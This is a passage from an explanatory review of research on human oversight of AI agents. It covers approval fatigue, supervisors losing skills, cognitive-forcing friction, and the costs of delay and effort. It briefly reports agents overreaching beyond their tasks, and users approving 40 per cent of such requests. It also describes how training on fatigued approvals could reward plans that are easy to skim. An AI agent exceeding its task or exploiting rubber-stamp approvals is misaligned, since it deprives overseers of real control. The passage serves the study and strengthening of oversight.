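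*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that gaps in user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request did not show what the action would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

People also approve harmful requests that they do see. In an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who were asked to approve an agent's actions as it worked accepted 96 of the 238 requests (40 per cent) that went beyond its task. Among the first 94 participants in the analysis, permission rules that people wrote in advance blocked 25 percentage points less of this overreach than approval during the work did.

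Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the problem gets worse with time because overseeing an agent wears down the skills it requires. A supervisor needs to know the work well enough to recognise a mistake, but gets less practice when an agent does it. As the agent becomes more reliable, supervisors step in less often and are less prepared when they need to. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983. Mitchell and colleagues add that a company may train its agent on users' approvals. If tired users approve any plan that is easy to skim, the training will reward such plans.

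The evidence is stronger for some steps than for others. Approval fatigue is well documented, and the argument about skills fits the experience of radiation oncology staff who found themselves accepting treatment plans without knowing the reasons for them. Much of the other evidence on lost skills that Mitchell and colleagues cite concerns other kinds of automation or comes from users' own accounts. The training loop is a prediction. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that search engines return documents for people to evaluate, while agents take actions that people have to authorise in the middle of a task. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it does not show that people will fail to adapt.

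Mitchell and colleagues suggest adding deliberate friction, such as making users record their own view before they see the agent's, or asking "what assumption does this approval rest on?" at important moments. Employers could also schedule breaks, rotate staff between tasks, and have them regularly do the work without AI. They could plant errors to check whether supervisors are still paying attention. Mitchell and colleagues tested none of these remedies and report no trial of rotation or unassisted practice with AI agents. They also warn that tracking people's attention is a form of workplace surveillance. Almog's experiment shows one way it could backfire, as image-labelling workers followed good advice less often when an evaluator could see their reliance on it.

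Friction has the best experimental support. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and a draft. Before they judged whether the draft was ready, some answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some considered what would happen if a key step changed, and some did both. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without increasing mental effort. Doing both was no better and may have been worse. The result still needs testing on agents that act, because a writing plan carries less risk than an agent with access to a company's files.

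Asking for approval less often may help as much as improving the requests. Suppose an agent makes 300 requests a day and a careful check takes 20 seconds. Checking them all would take 100 minutes, and few people would keep that up. If the agent could make the 270 most harmless changes without asking, checking the rest would take ten minutes. The danger is that somebody has to decide in advance which changes are harmless. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns against basing this decision on users' past approvals, because repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver.

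### Effort, unequal benefits and delay

Designers often object that people dislike interfaces that make them think, usually citing Buçinca and colleagues, whose evidence is mixed. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than immediate advice (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They were also slightly less keen to use them often and trusted the AI slightly less, but neither of the last two differences was statistically significant. Participants who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. The users who switched off their agents' requests are stronger evidence that people avoid friction when they can.

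People's preferences are also a poor guide to which friction works. Participants in the study by Ghosh and colleagues found the questions about changed steps more helpful, although the questions about assumptions worked better. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), half of the 180 participants answered two questions about their preferences before the assistant made a recommendation. They were more satisfied than the others, but spent less time checking its answers and more often accepted them unchanged, even when an answer broke a stated requirement. They overlooked such mistakes most often on the topics the questions had covered, perhaps because they felt the assistant had understood them.

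Cognitive forcing may mostly help people who already enjoy thinking. Buçinca and colleagues measured this trait, known as need for cognition. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2 to 11 per cent among people high in the trait. Among people low in it, the share rose from 3 to 6 per cent, which was not a significant gain. On the easier task of identifying the ingredient, both groups gained about equally (from 8 to 29 per cent and from 9 to 26 per cent), so the inequality may appear mainly on harder tasks. This matters when someone else bears the consequences, since the help a job-seeker gets should not depend on whether their counsellor enjoys thinking. Employers could reduce the inequality with training and more time, though none of these studies tested either.

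How much a delay matters depends on the job. The extra 20 seconds that Benk and Miller measured would hardly matter to a counsellor in a ten-minute meeting, but they would add more than five hours of work for someone who reviews 1,000 online comments a day. Where a late decision is dangerous, a forced pause could do more harm than the mistakes it prevents. A nurse whose phone alerts them that a patient has fallen should see the alarm and the picture immediately.
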